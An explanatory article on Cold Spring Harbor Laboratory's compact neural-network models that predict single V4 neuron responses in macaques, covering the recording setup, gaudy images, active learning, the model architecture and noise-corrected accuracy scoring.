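# Cold Spring Harbor's email-sized AI model of neurons in the primate visual system

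## What was built, and the background needed to understand it

In February 2026, four neuroscientists published a *Nature* paper describing a set of very small artificial neural networks that predict the activity of single neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Each neuron has its own network, which the researchers call a compact model. It takes a still picture and returns one number that predicts how strongly the neuron will respond. The work centres on V4, an area roughly halfway along the chain of brain areas that process the shape and identity of what an animal sees.

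Cowley, Stan and colleagues first trained a large model with 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on recordings from V4. They then compressed it into networks with 5,000 times fewer parameters and comparable accuracy, as they report in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026). A network of that size fits easily into an email, which is why the press called it email-sized.

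A compact model predicts how many spikes one V4 neuron will fire in response to a photograph. It does not recognise or label the object shown, and it separates cats from dogs only as far as that neuron fires differently for the two. The team modelled a couple of hundred V4 neurons one at a time, with still pictures, and left out attention, adaptation and the variation in a neuron's firing from one showing to the next. A caption in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's news release, *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, therefore greatly overstates the work when it credits the team with having "recreated the primate visual system". Michigan Public's radio story, *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026), more accurately describes a simulation of just one part of the visual system.

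The published results here come from the *Nature* article's abstract. The methods and most of the numbers come from an earlier version, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, which Cowley, Stan and colleagues posted in November 2023, before journal review. The final article may differ from it in places.

### Neurons, receptive fields and the route to V4

A neuron sends signals as spikes, brief electrical pulses that hardly vary in size, so experimenters mostly count them. In this work, a neuron's response to a picture is the number of spikes it fires in a 100-millisecond window that starts 50 milliseconds after the picture appears. The delay allows time for the signal to travel from the eye to V4. The count varies somewhat each time the same picture is shown, so the researchers show it repeatedly and average the counts. A compact model has to predict this average, but not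 the timing of spikes within the window.

Each visual neuron also has a receptive field, the patch of the visual field in which a stimulus can change its firing. Vision scientists measure receptive fields in degrees of visual angle; a thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide. According to *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information*, a receptive field near the centre of gaze spans 0.5 to 2 degrees in V1, while fields typically span 2 to 10 degrees in V4 and 10 to 30 in IT.

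V1, V2, V4 and IT (the inferotemporal cortex) are successive areas of the ventral pathway, the part of the visual cortex that handles form and object recognition. V1 comes first and receives signals from the retina through a relay deep in the brain. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied cats and found two main types of cell in V1, which Lindsay (2020) describes in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*. A simple cell fires for a light or dark bar at one angle and one location. A complex cell also prefers one angle but fires just as strongly when the bar moves a little, probably because it collects signals from several simple cells with the same angle and neighbouring locations.

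Further along the pathway, neurons respond to larger and more complex stimuli. Some V4 neurons respond to the curvature of an object's outline at a particular place on the object, such as a bulge on its right side, as Gardner, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*. Neurons in IT respond to whole complex shapes, largely regardless of the shape's size or position on the retina.

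V4 is hard to model partly because its neurons respond to so many different things. *Mapping curvature domains in human V4 using CBV-sensitive layer-fMRI at 3T* lists colour, luminance, texture, orientation, curvature, motion and the slight difference between the two eyes' views. In V1, an experimenter can show striped patterns at every angle and stripe width and be fairly confident that one of them will drive the neuron. There is no equally obvious set of test pictures for V4. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes the problem as circular, because finding out what an area encodes requires showing it the best stimulus, and identifying that stimulus requires knowing what the area encodes.

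Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) also found V4 neurons harder to predict than V1 neurons. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, they used one family of networks to predict responses in both areas of the same two monkeys. Their best model accounted for about half of the picture-driven variation in V1 responses and about an eighth in V4. These scores depend heavily on the neurons, the pictures and the fitting method, and other groups have predicted V4 responses much better. But because this study used the same method for both areas, the method alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

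### How a convolutional network works

The compact models, the large model and most competing models are convolutional neural networks, a design inspired by Hubel and Wiesel's findings. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a working model made of alternating layers of units that imitate simple and complex cells. Lindsay notes that modern networks keep this basic plan and add better training and far more data.

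The basic part is the filter, a small grid of weights. For example, a three-by-three filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The filter slides across a black-and-white picture, and at each position it multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel underneath and adds up the nine products. If the patch under the filter is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) in the middle and on the right, the sum is 3. An evenly bright patch gives 0, and a patch that is bright on the left and dark elsewhere gives −3. The sums form a new image, called an activity map, with high values wherever the picture has a vertical edge with light to its right.

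The network then sets every negative value in the map to zero, an operation called the ReLU (rectified linear unit). This step, or one like it, allows two filters in a row to compute things that no single filter can. Without it, they would amount to one larger filter, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

Each layer has many filters, each of which produces its own map, and the next layer's filters work on those maps instead of on the picture. A second-layer filter can therefore detect a corner by combining a horizontal edge in one place with a vertical edge in another. It also covers a wider area: with five-by-five filters, a value in the first layer depends on a patch of the picture 5 pixels across, and a value in the second on a patch 9 pixels across. Deeper layers respond to larger and more complex patterns, much as neurons do from V1 to IT. An object-recognition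 network finally turns its last maps into a score for each category, while a compact model ends with a weighted sum that gives a single predicted response.

Most of the parameters are filter weights, and their number grows quickly. A five-by-five filter on a colour picture has 75 weights, 25 each for red, green and blue, so a hundred such filters have 7,500. If the next layer also has a hundred filters, each with a separate five-by-five grid for every one of the hundred maps before it, that layer has 250,000 weights. Recognition networks have many layers, often with several hundred filters in each, so they have tens of millions of weights.

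Training sets a network's parameters. It starts with random values, compares the network's output with the right answers on a batch of examples, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. A network with many parameters and few examples can overfit, which means it fits chance details of its examples along with the real pattern and then does badly on new pictures. Overfitting is a constant worry with neural data because the V4 recording sessions typically covered only about 2,000 different pictures each, whereas a standard recognition network trains on more than a million.

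### The linear-nonlinear model

Neuroscientists had a much simpler tool before any of this, the linear-nonlinear or LN model. It has one filter as large as the receptive field and applies it in one place:

response = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the brightnesses of the pixels, the w's are the filter's weights, b is a constant, and f is a fixed curve that turns the sum into a firing rate, for instance by cutting off negative values. The sum is linear and the curve is not, which gives the model its name. The model's great advantage is that its weights, drawn as a picture, show what the neuron responds to, such as a white spot ringed with black for one type of cell in the retina, or a patch of stripes at some angle for a neuron in V1.

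In the preprint, Cowley and colleagues say that LN models accurately predict responses in the retina and V1, which is true for simple stimuli such as stripes but overstated for anything else. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) tested 166 V1 neurons with photographs and textures derived from them. An LN model explained 16% of the explainable variation in the responses, a bank of hand-designed edge filters explained 46%, and convolutional networks explained about 50%. *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* (Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues, 2026) finds that even in the retina, the standard models poorly capture effects that matter for natural scenes. The LN model is therefore more useful as a standard of readability than of accuracy, and V1 is less well predicted than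 the comparison with V4 implies.

In V4 the model fails outright, and for some neurons no choice of weights could make it work. Some V4 neurons appear to respond to a small bright dot anywhere within their receptive field, but only weakly to a large bright disc. To match the response to dots, the filter needs positive weights at every spot where a dot works. A large disc covers all those spots at once, so it produces a larger weighted sum than any dot. As long as a larger sum means a larger response, the model will wrongly predict a stronger response to the disc. It needs at least one more stage to match these neurons.

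### Networks trained to recognise objects

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues showed that the extra stages could be taken ready-made from computer vision. To build what they now call a task-driven model, researchers start with a convolutional network trained to name the objects in photographs. They freeze its parameters and show it the pictures that a monkey has seen. For each recorded neuron, they find the weighted sum of the activity in one of the network's layers that best matches the neuron's responses, and then test the match on pictures not used in the fitting.

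This beat every earlier method in V4 and IT, although the networks had not been trained on neural data. According to Lindsay, the study also found that networks that were better at recognising objects predicted the neurons better, and that the order of the layers matched the order of the areas, with the last layer predicting IT best and the layer before it predicting V4 best. Many researchers took this as evidence that V4's purpose is object recognition. The 2024 comparison by Cadena and colleagues gives this view some support. Among 23 networks of identical design, trained on the same pictures for different tasks, those trained to classify scenes and objects predicted V4 best. The next best, trained on three-dimensional properties such as the orientation of surfaces, were not far behind, so V4 may serve other purposes as well.

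Instead of borrowing a network, researchers can fit all of a model's parameters to neural recordings. Cadena and colleagues called this the data-driven approach in 2019 and found that it worked about as well in V1 as borrowing a network, but needed far more recordings to do so. The large model of V4 combines the two approaches by passing the activity of a middle layer in a frozen recognition network through further networks that Cowley's team trained on V4 responses.

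All of this improved prediction but did little for understanding. The models have tens of millions of parameters between the picture and the predicted response, so nobody can follow the steps in between. In the preprint, Cowley and colleagues ask, "Have we simply replaced one complicated system in vivo with another in silico?"

To answer this question, the researchers looked for the smallest model that was still accurate. They reasoned that if even that model needed millions of parameters, one might as well give up on tracing individual circuits and study only what whole layers do. They report that it came out closer to an LN model, so a person could inspect its filters one at a time and work out how the response arises.

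A small model is easier to understand than a large one, but the brain may not compute its answer in the same way. Lindsay distinguishes a functional model, which only has to give the same outputs as the real system for the same inputs, from a mechanistic model, whose parts must also correspond to the real parts. Accurate predictions for new pictures show that a compact model is a good functional model of its neuron. Showing that its filters correspond to anything in V1, V2 or V4 requires separate evidence. The wider field has not settled how far prediction leads to explanation, and several well-funded teams are building much larger models of the brain. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covered a published exchange on this question between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault.

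### How the work came about, and who did it

Cowley earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2018, worked at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute and joined the faculty at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 2022. The laboratory says his group aims to choose stimuli during an experiment so that a model learns as much as possible from limited recording time, and to reduce accurate models to as few parameters as possible.

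*Identifying and adaptively perturbing compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, 2022), a conference abstract written with three co-authors and presented in Lisbon in March 2022, was the first public account of the V4 project. It reported a large model of 90 million parameters and compact models 1,000 times smaller, and it mentioned neurons that respond to small dots. In the preprint of November 2023, the large model had 60 million parameters and the compact models were about 5,000 times smaller. The *Nature* article of 25 February 2026 keeps those two figures and adds compact models for V1 and IT.

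A second project, on fruit flies, ran alongside this one. In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (2024), Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues trained a network to predict a male fly's movements and song during courtship from what he saw. They silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and filmed the males courting females. Whenever the training data came from a fly with one type silenced, they set the matching unit in the network to zero, a procedure they call knockout training. They compared the network's units with recordings from real neurons only afterwards. The laboratory's release describes this as previous work in which Cowley trained AI to anticipate neural responses, which is not quite accurate, because the network was trained on behaviour. The V4 models, by contrast, start from neural recordings and contain no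 behaviour.

According to the preprint, all four authors designed the V4 study. Cowley supplied the pictures, built and analysed the models and wrote the paper. Patricia Stan recorded the neurons and ran the experiments with Cowley. Pecchia's *Small Models, Big Insights into Vision* lists her as a postdoctoral associate in biomedical engineering at Carnegie Mellon. Matthew Smith, a professor of biomedical engineering at Carnegie Mellon, and Jonathan Pillow, a professor at Princeton, are the paper's joint senior authors. The recordings took place at Carnegie Mellon, with three adult male rhesus macaques.

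## Recording the neurons and choosing the pictures

The models are based on 50 recording sessions between September 2019 and November 2021. Cowley and colleagues' preprint lists the pictures, repeats and neurons for every session, and the record of the *Nature* article links to a public dataset.

### The electrodes and the task

The team implanted an array of 96 electrodes in V4 in the left half of each monkey's brain. The electrodes were 0.4 mm apart, so each array sampled a patch of cortex less than 4 mm across. They were 1 mm long, and their tips probably reached the middle layers of the cortex. The team did not confirm this, because doing so would have meant killing the animals to examine the tissue.

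During a session, a metal post held the monkey's head still in front of a screen. Each trial began with a blue dot. Once the monkey had looked at the dot for 150 milliseconds, six or eight pictures appeared in turn, off to one side, where they covered the neurons' receptive fields. Each picture stayed up for 100 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for another 100. Then the dot vanished, a new one appeared about 10 degrees away, and the monkey got a drink for moving its eyes to it. If the monkey looked away too soon, it got no drink and waited a second for the next trial. The team still used any picture from a failed trial if the monkey had kept looking at the dot while that picture was showing.

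A new picture appeared every 200 milliseconds. The team counted spikes in one 100-millisecond window per picture and ignored spikes in the 100 milliseconds between windows. They reshuffled the pictures for every repeat, which helps average out any after-effect of the previous picture.

The pictures were 112 pixels square and spanned 8 to 11 degrees of visual angle, depending on the monkey. Their centres lay roughly 5 to 14 degrees from the point of gaze, below it and to the right. These neurons therefore serve peripheral vision, so the models provide little information about V4 neurons that serve the centre of gaze.

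### What counts as a neuron

An electrode picks up spikes from any cell close to its tip. Software separated the spikes from electrical noise. The team dropped units that fired less than once a second or whose responses differed too little between pictures relative to their variability. This left 21 to 89 neurons per session, with a median of 58.

Some of these "neurons" are probably several neighbouring cells whose spikes the software could not separate. If one cell responds most to dots and its neighbour to edges, their combined spike count will rise for both, and a model that predicts this count accurately will not describe any single real neuron. Cowley and colleagues suspect that their loose criteria for including neurons are a main reason why a standard task-driven model predicts their neurons less well than it predicts another laboratory's. That laboratory kept only well-isolated cells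 that it could follow across sessions.

The arrays stayed in place for months, so they must have recorded many of the same cells on different days. But an array can shift slightly when the monkey moves about its cage, and scar-like tissue builds up around the electrodes. The number of detectable neurons also changed from day to day. The team therefore treated the neurons from each session as a new set instead of guessing which ones matched. The large model has separate final weights for each session but shares all its earlier trained stages across sessions.

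This avoids false matches and keeps neurons that appeared on only one day, but it means each neuron's own weights depend on a single session's pictures. It also inflates the neuron count. The sessions add up to about 2,950 neurons, but the number of distinct cells is unknown and surely much smaller. A related weakness is that one test session, on 25 October 2020, came a day after a training session with the same array, so the model had probably already been trained on many of the same cells, though not on the same pictures.

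### More pictures or more repeats

A session lasted several hours and ended when the monkey had drunk enough to lose interest. This limited the total number of showings, which the team could use for more pictures or for more repeats of each.

Averaging a neuron's responses over repeated showings of a picture reduces noise, but halving the error takes four times as many showings. If the neuron's count typically varies by 4 spikes from one showing to the next, the average of 4 showings is typically off by 2 spikes, and the average of 16 by 1.

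On October 18, 2021, a monkey was shown 3,000 pictures about 10 times each, for data to train the model. On October 22, the same monkey was shown fewer pictures more often, 1,600 of them about 20 times each, for data to test it. Each session had roughly 30,000 showings, which took about 100 minutes, counting only the pictures and grey screens.

Training can use fewer repeats because the model fits thousands of pictures at once, and random errors in their averages partly cancel. In one training session, 2,000 pictures had only 2 repeats each. Testing needs steadier averages because noise in a neuron's average looks like a model error. The team discarded any picture shown only once, because one showing can't reveal how much the response varies.

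The preprint gives a total of about 78,000 pictures and describes them as training data, but its own session list reaches that figure only when the test sessions are included. The 44 training sessions account for about 71,000:

| Type of picture | Number in training sessions | Chosen using an earlier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 28,300 | No |
| Gaudy images | 14,300 | No |
| Active learning | 6,300 | Yes |
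| Pictures predicted to produce the strongest responses | 11,200 | Yes |
| Pictures made to test the compact models | 8,700 | Yes |
| Dots and stripes | 1,600 | No |
| Pictures from another laboratory's study | 600 | No |

This is a large collection for the field. For comparison, *TVSD* (2024), a public dataset from the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, covers two macaques and about 22,000 pictures. However, the V4 total here is spread over many sessions, and no neuron's final weights are based on more than 3,000 pictures.

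### Random photographs and gaudy images

The random photographs came from a pool of 12 million uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. The team cropped them to squares and shrank them. The photographs have no labels and don't have to show any particular object. Cowley and colleagues chose this source mainly to avoid ImageNet, the collection used to train the borrowed recognition networks.

Random photographs are a safe but inefficient choice, since many of them add little to what a model has already learned. In *High-contrast "gaudy" images improve the training of deep neural network models*, Cowley and Pillow (2020) looked for pictures that help a model learn more per showing. They started from a result in statistics about neurons that only add up weighted pixels.

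Take a neuron that depends on one pixel, with response = w × x + noise, where x is the difference between the pixel's brightness and its average. After N pictures, the expected squared error in the estimate of w is

σ² / (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Ten pictures with x at 10 or −10 give an error of σ²/1,000. Ten with x at 100 or −100 give σ²/100,000, which is a hundred times smaller. It is easier to find the slope of a line from points that lie far apart. The neuron's responses do not appear in the formula, so an experimenter could choose the best pictures before recording anything.

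When pictures have many pixels, the most useful new picture varies strongly in the ways that earlier pictures varied least. Finding such pictures exactly takes heavy computation, so Cowley and Pillow pushed every pixel to an extreme value as a shortcut and called the results gaudy images.

The preprint's version of the recipe sets each of a pixel's three colour values to 255 if it is above the picture's average for that colour, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose a picture has two pixels, one orange (red 240, green 150, blue 60) and one plum (red 160, green 70, blue 100). The averages are 200 for red, 110 for green and 80 for blue. The orange pixel becomes bright yellow (255, 255, 0), and the plum pixel becomes pure blue (0, 0, 255). A gaudy image can contain only eight colours, but its outlines usually remain easy to recognise.

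The 2020 paper used a single average over all three colours. In the example, that average is 130, so the plum pixel would turn red instead of blue. Anyone repeating the work needs to know which rule applies, because the two rules can give quite different pictures.

### Active learning and the closed loop

Gaudy images don't depend on what the model has learned so far, whereas active learning uses the current model to find pictures that should correct it. The large model averages the predictions of 25 small networks, which start from different random values and so make different mistakes. Their predictions tend to agree when the recordings leave little doubt about the response and to differ when the networks have to extrapolate.

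Suppose three of these networks predict one neuron's response to two candidate pictures. They predict 10, 11 and 12 spikes for picture A, and 2, 11 and 20 for picture B. Both sets of predictions average 11, but the variance is 0.67 for A and 54 for B, so the method picks B. If the neuron then fires 19 spikes for B, at least two of the networks were badly wrong, and retraining will correct them. Showing picture A would probably have changed the networks little.

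The team ran this calculation on 500,000 random photographs at a time. They averaged the variance over all the neurons of the latest session and chose the pictures with the highest averages for the next session. The method relies on the pictures with the most disagreement also having the largest prediction errors, as Cowley and Pillow had found in their earlier simulations. The method cannot find mistakes that all the networks share, and they may well share some because they all receive their input from the same frozen recognition network.

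The team worked in a closed loop. After each recording session, they extracted the spikes, retrained the large model on all the sessions so far, and used it to choose new pictures for the next one. They updated the model between sessions rather than after each picture because extracting the spikes takes too long to do while the monkey is watching. From 19 to 24 October 2020, they recorded one monkey every day. Half of each day's pictures were random photographs, a quarter were chosen by active learning, and a quarter were gaudy images.

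No model is needed to choose gaudy images, so strictly speaking they are not part of the loop. Active learning supplied only about 9% of the training pictures. The loop's share rises to more than a third if it includes the pictures that the team selected or synthesized to produce strong responses or to test the compact models. The team later reused many of these pictures for training.

Related experiments use pictures for which competing models make different predictions, to find out which model is wrong. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* describes a review by Tal Golan, Heiko Schütt and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of such experiments. Cowley's team instead used disagreement among near-copies of one model to improve it.

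### Whether the chosen pictures helped

The 2020 evidence came entirely from simulations. Cowley and Pillow took 100 signals from the middle of one recognition network, treated them as neurons, and trained a second network to predict them. Training ran for 30 simulated sessions of 500 pictures each. Sets that were half gaudy and half ordinary led to better predictions of responses to ordinary photographs than sets of ordinary photographs alone. They also did as well as or better than three kinds of active learning, including one based on disagreement. Purely gaudy sets did worse than the mixture because they differed too much from the test photographs.

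Most of the benefit came from sharp edges. Blurring the gaudy images reduced the benefit, while changing only the 10% of pixels with the strongest edges worked at least as well as changing every pixel. Strong edges strongly activate a network's early filters, which then pass more varied activity to the later layers.

However, the simulated neurons were parts of artificial networks, and Cowley and Pillow left open whether real neurons would respond to gaudy images in the same way. The gain may also be mainly in speed. In their simplest simulations, with one filter and either no output curve or a ReLU, ordinary photographs did as well as gaudy images after about 50 sessions. The faster gain is still useful to an experimenter who has only a few dozen sessions.

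The preprint reports a test on real V4 neurons. Cowley and colleagues used the 30 training sessions that included both random photographs and chosen pictures (active learning or gaudy images). They trained the large model once on random photographs and once on an equal number of chosen pictures, then scored both versions on the four test sessions, which contained only random photographs. The version trained on chosen pictures predicted the responses better.

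This is good evidence because the test favoured the losing model, which had trained on the same kind of picture used in the test, while the other model had not. Both kinds of picture also came from the same sessions, so differences between days or monkeys cannot explain the result. But the preprint shows the advantage only as a gap between two curves, without giving its size. The comparison also combines the two methods of choosing pictures. Gaudy images were more than twice as common as active-learning pictures, so they may have produced most of the advantage, in which case gaudy images, the simpler method, would have been enough.

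### What the design leaves out

All the pictures were still, so the recordings don't show how V4 neurons respond to movement. The monkeys also kept their eyes on a dot, whereas a monkey normally moves its eyes several times a second and chooses where to look. V4 activity changes when a monkey prepares an eye movement.

Attention also affects V4. The monkeys had no reason to attend to the pictures, since their reward depended only on the dots, and the team did not vary where the monkeys attended. The models therefore describe V4 in an animal waiting for a dot to move. The same neurons might respond differently if the animal were searching the pictures for food.

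A single count per picture also does not show how a response changes over time. Counting stops 150 milliseconds after the picture appears, so it leaves out later spikes, including any caused by late signals from other brain areas. Because the pictures are so brief, the recordings cannot show how a neuron adapts to something that stays in view for a second or more.

Finally, one of the three monkeys supplied 29 of the 50 sessions and more than half of the training pictures.

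## Building the large model and scoring its predictions

More than 70,000 training pictures is a small collection by deep learning standards, so Cowley's team used a ready-made recognition network for the early processing and trained only the later stages on V4 responses.

### From a picture to 25 predictions

The ready-made network is ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet to name the objects in photographs. The model uses ResNet50 only up to a middle layer, which turns each picture into 1,024 activity maps of 14 by 14 values. The team picked this layer because its activity best predicted V4 responses in a validation session kept separate from training and testing. They froze all of ResNet50's weights.

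Twenty-five small networks of identical design then read these maps. The layer sizes in Cowley and colleagues' preprint give the following weight counts for each network:

| Stage | Output | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: mixes the 1,024 maps into 512 | 14 × 14 × 512 | 524,000 |
| Layer 2: three-by-three filters, moved two steps at a time | 7 × 7 × 512 | 267,000 |
| Layers 3 to 6: four identical blocks | 7 × 7 × 512 | 335,000 per block |

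That makes about 2.1 million weights per network and 53 million for all 25. The frozen layers of ResNet50 account for most of the remaining 7 million or so.

The team used separable convolutions, which work in two steps. In layer 2, each input map first gets a single three-by-three filter (512 × 9 weights). Each output map is then a weighted sum of the filtered maps (512 × 512 weights). An ordinary convolution would use a separate three-by-three grid for every pair of input and output maps, which would take 512 × 512 × 9 weights, or about 2.4 million. The separable version needs about a ninth as many. The compact models also use separable convolutions.

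Each of the four blocks applies two separable convolutions with 256 filters each, expands the result back to 512 maps, and adds it to the block's input. This shortcut, called a skip connection, makes deep networks easier to train because each block only has to learn a correction to its input.

### The readout for each neuron

Each small network turns its final 7 × 7 × 512 values into one predicted response per neuron, and the large model averages the 25 networks' predictions. The simplest way to compute a response is a weighted sum with a separate weight for each value. That takes 25,088 weights per neuron, but a session typically has only about 2,000 pictures to fit them to.

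The team used a factorized readout instead:

response = Σₖ mₖ (Σᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ Xᵢⱼₖ) + b

Here Xᵢⱼₖ is the value at position (i, j) in map k. The spatial weights sᵢⱼ describe where in the picture the neuron is sensitive, the mixing weights mₖ describe which features drive it, and b is a constant. All 512 maps share one set of 49 spatial weights, so the neuron needs 49 + 512 = 561 weights, about 45 times fewer than if each map had its own set. On ResNet50's own middle layer, the reduction is larger, from 200,704 weights to 1,220.

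The drawback of the factorized readout is that it assumes a neuron responds to every feature in the same places. A neuron that responds to a horizontal edge at the top of its receptive field and a vertical edge at the bottom violates this assumption. The trained layers can partly compensate by building a map for the combination. In practice, the factorized readout predicted slightly better than the full one, with median scores of 0.61 versus 0.59 for the large model and 0.46 versus 0.43 for ResNet50.

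### Training and testing

Each session has its own readouts. Whenever training moved to a session, the team set that session's readout weights to zero, kept the 25 shared networks' weights from earlier sessions, and then trained both together. Starting from readout weights saved from an earlier pass led to overfitting.

The team also rescaled every neuron's responses to the same spread so the busiest neurons would not dominate training. They kept the version of the model that did best on the validation session. Adam, a very common training method, performed poorly across sessions, and plain stochastic gradient descent worked better. The preprint sometimes gives 45 training sessions instead of 44, but its breakdown of the 50 sessions leaves only 44 for training.

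The team tested the model on 219 neurons from four sessions of random photographs. They kept the shared networks fixed, fitted new readouts to the responses to three quarters of a session's pictures, and predicted the responses to the remaining quarter. They did this four times, holding out a different quarter each time. The large model therefore can't predict a new neuron's responses without recordings from it. Fitting a readout requires several hundred responses to estimate which part of the image affects the neuron and which features it responds to most strongly.

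### Allowing for a neuron's own variability

Even a perfect model would not match the recorded averages exactly, because averaging a few repeats doesn't remove all the noise. The preprint corrects for this with a formula from Pospisil and Bair's *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (2021).

Suppose a neuron sees five pictures, twice each:

| Picture | A | B | C | D | E |
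|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted spikes | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Recorded average | 4 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 16 |

Ordinary R² here is the squared correlation between the two rows. Both rows average 10. The predictions differ from that average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the recordings by −6, 2, 0, −2 and 6. The products of the paired differences add up to 20, and the squared differences add up to 10 for the predictions and 80 for the recordings. So R² = 20² / (10 × 80) = 0.50, and the model seems to explain half of the variation.

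Now suppose that the count for a single picture has a variance of 20 from one showing to the next. An average of two showings then has a noise variance of 20 / 2 = 10. The corrected formula subtracts the expected effect of this noise from the top and the bottom:

noise-corrected R² = (20² − 10 × 10) / (10 × 80 − 10 × 4 × 10) = 300 / 400 = 0.75

The 4 is the number of pictures minus one. The recordings vary by 80 in total, and noise is expected to contribute 40 of that. The model accounts for 40 of the 80, but 10 of those come from chance agreement with the noise. The model therefore explains 30 of the 40 not attributed to noise, or 75%.

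Five pictures would give a very unreliable estimate, so the test sessions had about 1,000 or more. The score also ignores scale, so the model in the example isn't penalized for predicting a range of 8 to 12 spikes for a neuron that ranges from 4 to 16. The correction removes only the noise in the test. Pospisil and Bair point out that a model fitted to limited, noisy training data scores below what it could reach with unlimited data, so a design that scores 0.60 might score higher with more training data.

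### Why Brain-Score numbers are higher

In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) set out to measure which recognition networks most resemble the brain. Schrimpf (2020) describes the resulting platform as a way to test models against experiments from many laboratories at once. The platform corrects for noise differently and gives higher scores for the same predictions.

The method splits the repeats of each picture into two halves, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages. If that correlation is ρ, then 2ρ / (1 + ρ) estimates s, the share of the variation in the full averages that comes from the pictures rather than noise. A perfect model would have an ordinary R² of s, so R² should be divided by s. *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* derives the same rule. It divides the correlation by the square root of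 the split-half correlation, so the squared correlation is divided by the split-half correlation only once.

According to the preprint's pseudocode, Brain-Score divides by s². If s = 0.8, a model that truly explains 60% of the picture-driven variation has an ordinary R² of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Dividing by s gives the correct 0.60, but dividing by s² = 0.64 gives 0.75. A model that truly explains 90% would score 1.13, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

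Cowley and colleagues found a gap of about this size in their own data. ResNet50's mean score was 0.41 with the newer formula and 0.54 with Brain-Score's, and some neurons scored above 1. They attribute this to too few repeats. More repeats would help by bringing s closer to 1, but the extra division causes the inflation when s is low.

A simulation by Pospisil and Bair supports this. They tested ten ways of scoring a model, including this split-half method, on simulated neurons whose averages were half noise. For a model that truly explained 50%, dividing by s² should give 0.25 / 0.25 = 1.0, and the split-half method averaged 1.04. Their own formula can also exceed 1 for a single neuron, since an unbiased estimate of a value near 1 must sometimes be too high, but these errors largely cancel across neurons.

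### How much better the large model predicts

The large model's median noise-corrected R² was 0.60 across the four test sessions. The scores for the individual sessions were 0.55, 0.63, 0.63 and 0.58, so the result does not depend on one animal. The best task-driven model, ResNet50 with a readout fitted to each neuron, scored 0.45. A ResNet50 with random weights scored 0.13.

That last figure shows how much the large model depends on object recognition. Cowley and colleagues call their model data-driven because they trained its later stages on neurons' responses, but its initial features come from a network trained on more than a million labelled photographs.

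The preprint puts the improvement at 50%, while Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's release has "more than 30%". Both can be right:

- Compared with the best rival, 0.60 / 0.45 = 1.33, an improvement of 33%.
- Compared with task-driven models in general, which scored about 0.40, 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, an improvement of 50%.

The release does not name its baseline, and it may use newer scores. The abstract of Cowley and colleagues' *Nature* article gives neither percentage. The smaller figure is the fairer comparison because someone who wants to predict V4 responses would choose the best existing model, not a typical one. The large model explains about 15 percentage points more of the picture-driven variation than ResNet50 and leaves about 40% unexplained.

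The preprint compares the large model with nine recognition networks, chosen because the Keras software library offered them for download. All nine date from 2014 to 2018, so a newer network might have scored closer to the large model.

### Four changes that raised accuracy

Cowley and colleagues tested four design choices by varying one at a time.

The first was to let the mapping from ResNet50 to the neurons be more than a weighted sum. When the team removed the ReLUs and the four blocks from the small networks, which left a purely linear mapping, the predictions were worse. ResNet50's features are suited to naming objects, and a V4 neuron may respond to a combination of them that no weighted sum can express. For example, it may respond to a curve only when a certain texture is absent.

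The second was to train on many sessions. Accuracy rose as the team added sessions, even though each session's neurons had their own readouts. The shared layers evidently learned features common to many V4 neurons, or at least to many near these three arrays.

The third was to average many networks. Each one overfits in its own way, and averaging cancels the errors that differ between them. If every network's error has a variance of 1 and any two networks share half of it, the average of n networks has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5 / n. That variance is 1 for one network, 0.52 for 25, and 0.51 for 40. Most of the reduction comes from the first few networks, and adding more never removes the shared half. The team trained 40 networks, compared subsets of them, and settled on 25, partly because active learning also needed a good measure of their disagreement.

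The fourth was to train on gaudy images and pictures chosen by active learning, as well as on random photographs.

These tests show that each choice helped, but not how much the gains overlap. For instance, more sessions also reduce overfitting, so they may leave less for averaging to correct.

### Neurons from another laboratory

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo reported a score of 0.89 for a task-driven model of V4, about twice what Cowley's team found for ResNet50. Bashivan's team had released their recordings, so Cowley's team could look for the reason for the difference.

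Cowley's team first fitted ResNet50 to the released recordings and got a Brain-Score value of 0.73. A factorized readout, which Bashivan's team had also used, raised it to 0.83. Cowley's team suspects that the remaining difference from Bashivan's result came from Bashivan's team altering the pictures to imitate the retina. With the newer formula, the 0.73 fell to 0.59, which was still almost 0.2 higher than the 0.41 for the Cowley team's own neurons.

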